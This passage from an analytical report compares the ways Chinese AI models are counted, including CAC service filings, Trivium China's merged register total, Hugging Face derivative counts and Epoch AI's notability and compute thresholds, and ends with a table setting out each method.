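The September and October additions also include one "human-like interactive" service. Separate rules for such services took effect in July 2026. Xie, Ren and Zhou explain that the rules cover services offering lasting emotional interaction, such as AI companions and virtual partners, but not ordinary customer service or office assistants. The one listed service may not be China's only companion app, because the category was only months old and the CAC may have listed earlier companions as ordinary services.

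第一财经's *上海市新增2款已备案生成式人工智能服务 Apple智能在列* (2026) reported that Apple filed through Shanghai. In November Shanghai's regulator announced that the existing filing, which covered phones, now also covered tablets and laptops, according to 第一财经's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026). The CAC's notice for September and October mentions one changed filing, possibly Apple's. The total rose by 133, the number of new filings, so the changed one was not counted again.

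Beijing and Shanghai together had more than two-fifths of all filings. Beijing had 296 on 24 August 2026, according to 界面's *北京市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or about 27% of the national total at the end of that month. Shanghai had 171 in mid-July and added 16 on 27 July, which makes at least 187, or 17%.

Beijing's share of filings seems to have fallen slightly. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) put it at 30%, with over 200 filings. The city also claimed 35% of filings and registrations combined, which does not fit the CAC's year-end totals. Beijing's 147 registrations were 34% of the national 435, so its combined share must be between 30% and 34%. The city probably used an older national total.

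These figures show where companies file, which may not be where the models were trained. Apple's entry counts towards Shanghai, although iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (2026) reports that the service relies on support from Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, and Baidu, based in Beijing.

### What the register leaves out

The register includes only models offered to the public in China, so it omits those meant only for internal use, research or customers abroad. Many of the industry models in the release counts may belong to these groups.

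Most foreign models are missing too. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Apple and Samsung are on the list, but a foreign brand's service does not necessarily use a foreign model. Apple, for example, uses Chinese partners.

New versions of a model are also hard to see in the register. Under the national standard, providers are to repeat the security assessment themselves after an important update, and Article 17 requires them to report changes to their filings. A chatbot can therefore probably move to a newer model and keep its existing entry.

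One service can also use several models, and the columns of the public list do not identify the underlying foundation models. The standard recommends that providers disclose these models to users, but assessors can treat this as optional. The list alone is therefore not enough to work out how many separately trained models the 1,245 services use.

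## The same developers under different counting rules

The CAC publishes both its list of generative AI services and the older register of deep-synthesis algorithms. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a 2025 study by the policy research firm Trivium China, adds the two together to get 3,739 generative AI tools as of April 2025. Of these, 3,234 came from the older register and 505 from the newer list.

### Two registers in one total

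Trivium China copied every record into a spreadsheet, with the tool's name, owner, province, purpose and intended customers, then added its own labels. It ran batches of queries through government databases to find state-linked owners and checked a sample of the results. It also had DeepSeek assign each tool to one sector and reviewed 500 of the choices.

The 505 entries match the official figures exactly if they include registrations. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, reports that at the end of March 2025 the CAC had 346 filings and local offices had registered 159 applications. Subtracting the second quarter's additions from the June totals that MLex reported gives the same two numbers. So 346 of the 3,739 entries, about 9%, were filings.

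The newsletter also gives 395 as the total number of deep-synthesis algorithms as of that date, about an eighth of Trivium China's figure. The 395 are almost certainly only the tenth batch, which the CAC had published on 12 March.

Trivium China warns that the merged total probably contains a few duplicates. One is PengCheng Mind, a state laboratory's foundation model with 200 billion parameters, which appears in both registers. There may be more than a few, because the registers overlap.

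Of the 3,739 tools, 1,104 were for other businesses to build on. Trivium China considers these more likely to be advanced, because a consumer app may run on another firm's technology. About 650 companies owned the 1,104 tools, after a rough allowance for subsidiaries. But the deep-synthesis rules also apply to suppliers of simple technology, so 1,104 is probably well above the number of serious model developers.

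The term "large model" (大模型) appears in 971 records. At least 466 of these must be in the algorithm register, because the newer list had only 505 entries. Trivium China doubts that China has hundreds of rivals to DeepSeek. It guesses that most of the 971 are lightly fine-tuned copies of foundation models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

Trivium China did not trace where the models came from, but some of its examples fit the guess. China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped the oil company PetroChina with its Kunlun model. State Grid, the electricity utility, announced that it would improve its Guangming model by distillation, training it on DeepSeek's output. Both state enterprises relied on technology companies, but their models did not necessarily begin as copies.

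A fuller check would be difficult because the public list does not name the foundation model underneath each filed model. A researcher could trace many apps only as far as a filed model, using the name and number of the filed or registered service, which the CAC requires apps to display.

State-linked bodies held about 834 entries, or 22%. Trivium China counts a company as state-linked even if a state investment fund holds only a small stake in it, although it treats Huawei and ByteDance as private. It also made at least one addition error, giving the three state telecoms companies 75 entries in total when their separate figures of 41, 38 and 6 add up to 85.

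The merged total has since grown much larger. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* draws on more than 6,000 records from the registry system up to November 2025, which it describes as records of generative AI models. Filings and registrations totaled only 1,183 by the end of that year, so at least four-fifths of the records must come from elsewhere, presumably the algorithm registers.

### Alibaba's 66 entries and DeepSeek's 3

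Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group had 66 of the 3,739 entries, more than any other company. The games and internet company NetEase had 37. DeepSeek and the start-up Moonshot AI had three each, although, according to Fudan University, DeepSeek's R1 model had briefly matched the best American model that February. A company with many subsidiaries and apps needs many entries. Alibaba's include a large model for its logistics company, a customer-service chatbot for its shopping site, a tool that writes up meetings and a generator of dance videos.

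A release count would depend on how the compilers treated versions. By August 2026 Alibaba had published more than 460 open models, which anyone can download and modify, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026). That is nearly a third of the 1,509 models in the Chinese total of July 2025. Alibaba had published fewer by that July, but the compilers probably still grouped many of its versions together or left them out. If they counted only model families, Alibaba's Qwen would be one item and DeepSeek's models one or two, so the developers would be about level.

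On Hugging Face, the usual measure is how many models other people have built from a developer's work. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists more than 113,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen and more than 200,000 tagged with its name. It lists 6,000 for DeepSeek but doesn't specify which measure that is. Alibaba's lead is about 19 to 1 if the DeepSeek figure counts models based on its work, or more than 33 to 1 if it counts tags.

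The Qwen figure reached 151,448 in August 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Alibaba may have included models on its own sharing platform, ModelScope, or used a looser definition, such as any model with a Qwen tag. Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, puts the increase at 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, which is consistent with the rise in its count since February. At that pace, about eight days of new Qwen derivatives would equal the entire Chinese model count of July 2025.

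Many derivatives hardly matter to anyone except their makers. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that about half of all models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* therefore includes only derivatives with more than five downloads.

Derivatives are also hard to assign to a single developer. One of the largest sources is Unsloth, an account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-train form. A model built on Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may add to Unsloth's count instead of Alibaba's. People can also modify a model on their own computers and never upload the result, so, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), no central source has complete information.

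Alibaba's lead is much smaller in a list limited to models that meet a standard of importance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 11 notable models from Alibaba in 2025, four from DeepSeek and one from Ant Group.

| What is counted | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in China's registers, April 2025 | 66 (with Ant Group) | 3 | 22 to 1 |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face, February 2026 | over 113,000 | about 6,000 | about 19 to 1 |
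| Notable models released in 2025 | 12 (with Ant Group) | 4 | 3 to 1 |

### Which models count as notable

For 2025, the AI Index counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The count of Chinese releases rose by about 1,031 in the 13 months to July 2025. On these figures, about 3 in 100 newly counted Chinese models appear to have met the AI Index's standard for notability, though the two periods only partly overlap.

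Stanford HAI takes its models from Epoch AI's database. A model has to exist in a trained form, include a learning component and have reliable documentation. Epoch AI then marks it as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 academic citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
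- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI usually lists only the version that took the most computing power to train. This largely explains how a company with more than 460 open models can have only 11 notable ones in a year.

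The figures for a given year change as Epoch AI adds models it had missed. Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025. Fudan University gives only 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, but those figures come from the previous edition. If releases fell to 50 American and 30 Chinese models in 2025, the 2024 figures must since have risen above those numbers. China's apparent doubling from 15 to 30 is therefore a result of revisions, and the 2025 figures may well rise too.

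The tests have changed as well. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older version of the rules, required only 1,000 citations, and Epoch AI still gives that number on one of its pages.

### A threshold for computing power

Epoch AI also keeps a list of large-scale models, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10²³ operations. Where developers do not publish the number, Epoch AI can estimate it with a simple formula:

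training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, more than eight times the threshold. A model with 1 billion parameters, the minimum for ISTIC's list, would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

According to Epoch AI, its database had 3,731 models from around the world in late November 2026. Of these, 1,128 met a notability test, and 521 were, or may have been, trained with at least 10²³ operations. The database goes back to 1950 and includes many small research models, so its total is close to Trivium China's 3,739 tools and the worldwide count of 3,755 models announced in Shanghai only by coincidence.

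The threshold does not exclude derivatives. Epoch AI counts a model's original training together with any later training, so a slightly modified copy of Llama 2 would also pass. About a fifth of the models in the database have a recorded base model, so they are derivatives.

Figures for training operations are also often missing, and some may be far off. Epoch AI has them for only 38% of its models, and it considers the least certain ones accurate only to within a factor of 30. A model with a speculative estimate of 3 × 10²³ operations could have used as little as 10²², a tenth of the threshold. Stanford HAI notes that comparisons of the two countries' training compute are not fully reliable for recent years, because American developers have not reported theirs.

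Chinese models are probably more likely to be missing altogether. Epoch AI looks for new models with a weekly automated Google search, and its staff add others from research papers, news and the announcements of leading laboratories. Less prominent models can take months to appear. Epoch AI could easily miss a Chinese steel company's model if it was announced only on a Chinese website and had no research paper. Such a model would probably fail the notability criteria anyway, but it might well pass the threshold for computing power if the company had built it on a large open model.

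In its figures by country, Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so a joint Chinese and American model counts for both.

### An early sample of 26 models

Different methods already gave very different counts before the hundred-model war. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, an April 2023 review by the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, covers 26 models from 2020 to 2022. ISTIC counted 60 for the same years.

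The 26 models were a sample for studying what Chinese models could do and who supported them, so 26 does not conflict with ISTIC's count of 79. The difference between them does not show that the number of Chinese models tripled in five months.

### The methods compared

| Count | Unit | Entry test | Left out | Can the total fall? | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTIC | Released models | At least 1 billion parameters | Smaller and unannounced models | No, it is a running total | 79 Chinese models, May 2023 |
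| CCID and CLSA | Launched models | Not stated in press reports | Unannounced models; for CLSA, apparently industry models | No for CCID; unclear for CLSA | About 130 Chinese models each, July and September 2023 |
| Shanghai conference, probably from CAICT | Released models | Not stated in press reports | Unannounced models, probably many derivatives | No, unless the definition changes | 1,509 Chinese models out of 3,755, July 2025 |
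| CAC filings | Services | Safety assessment and official review | Internal, research and export models | Only if the CAC removes closed services | 1,245, October 2026 |
| CAC registrations | Applications | Direct use of a filed model | Applications not offered to the public | Only if closed applications are removed | 955, October 2026 |
| Trivium China | Entries in two registers | Any entry | Tools outside both registers | Yes, if duplicates are removed | 3,739, April 2025 |
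| Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face | Uploaded models | Qwen as the base model | Models on other sites or never uploaded | Yes, if users delete models | 151,448, August 2026 |
| AI Index | Notable models released in a year | One of Epoch AI's tests of notability | Most derivatives and little-known models | Yes, each year has its own count | 30 Chinese and 50 American models for 2025 |
| Epoch AI's large-scale list | Trained models | Possibly 10²³ training operations or more | Smaller models and those Epoch AI has not found | Only through corrections | 521 worldwide, November 2026 |
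| Centre for the Governance of AI | Models chosen for study | Selection by the researchers | Every model outside the sample | Does not apply | 26 Chinese models, April 2023 |
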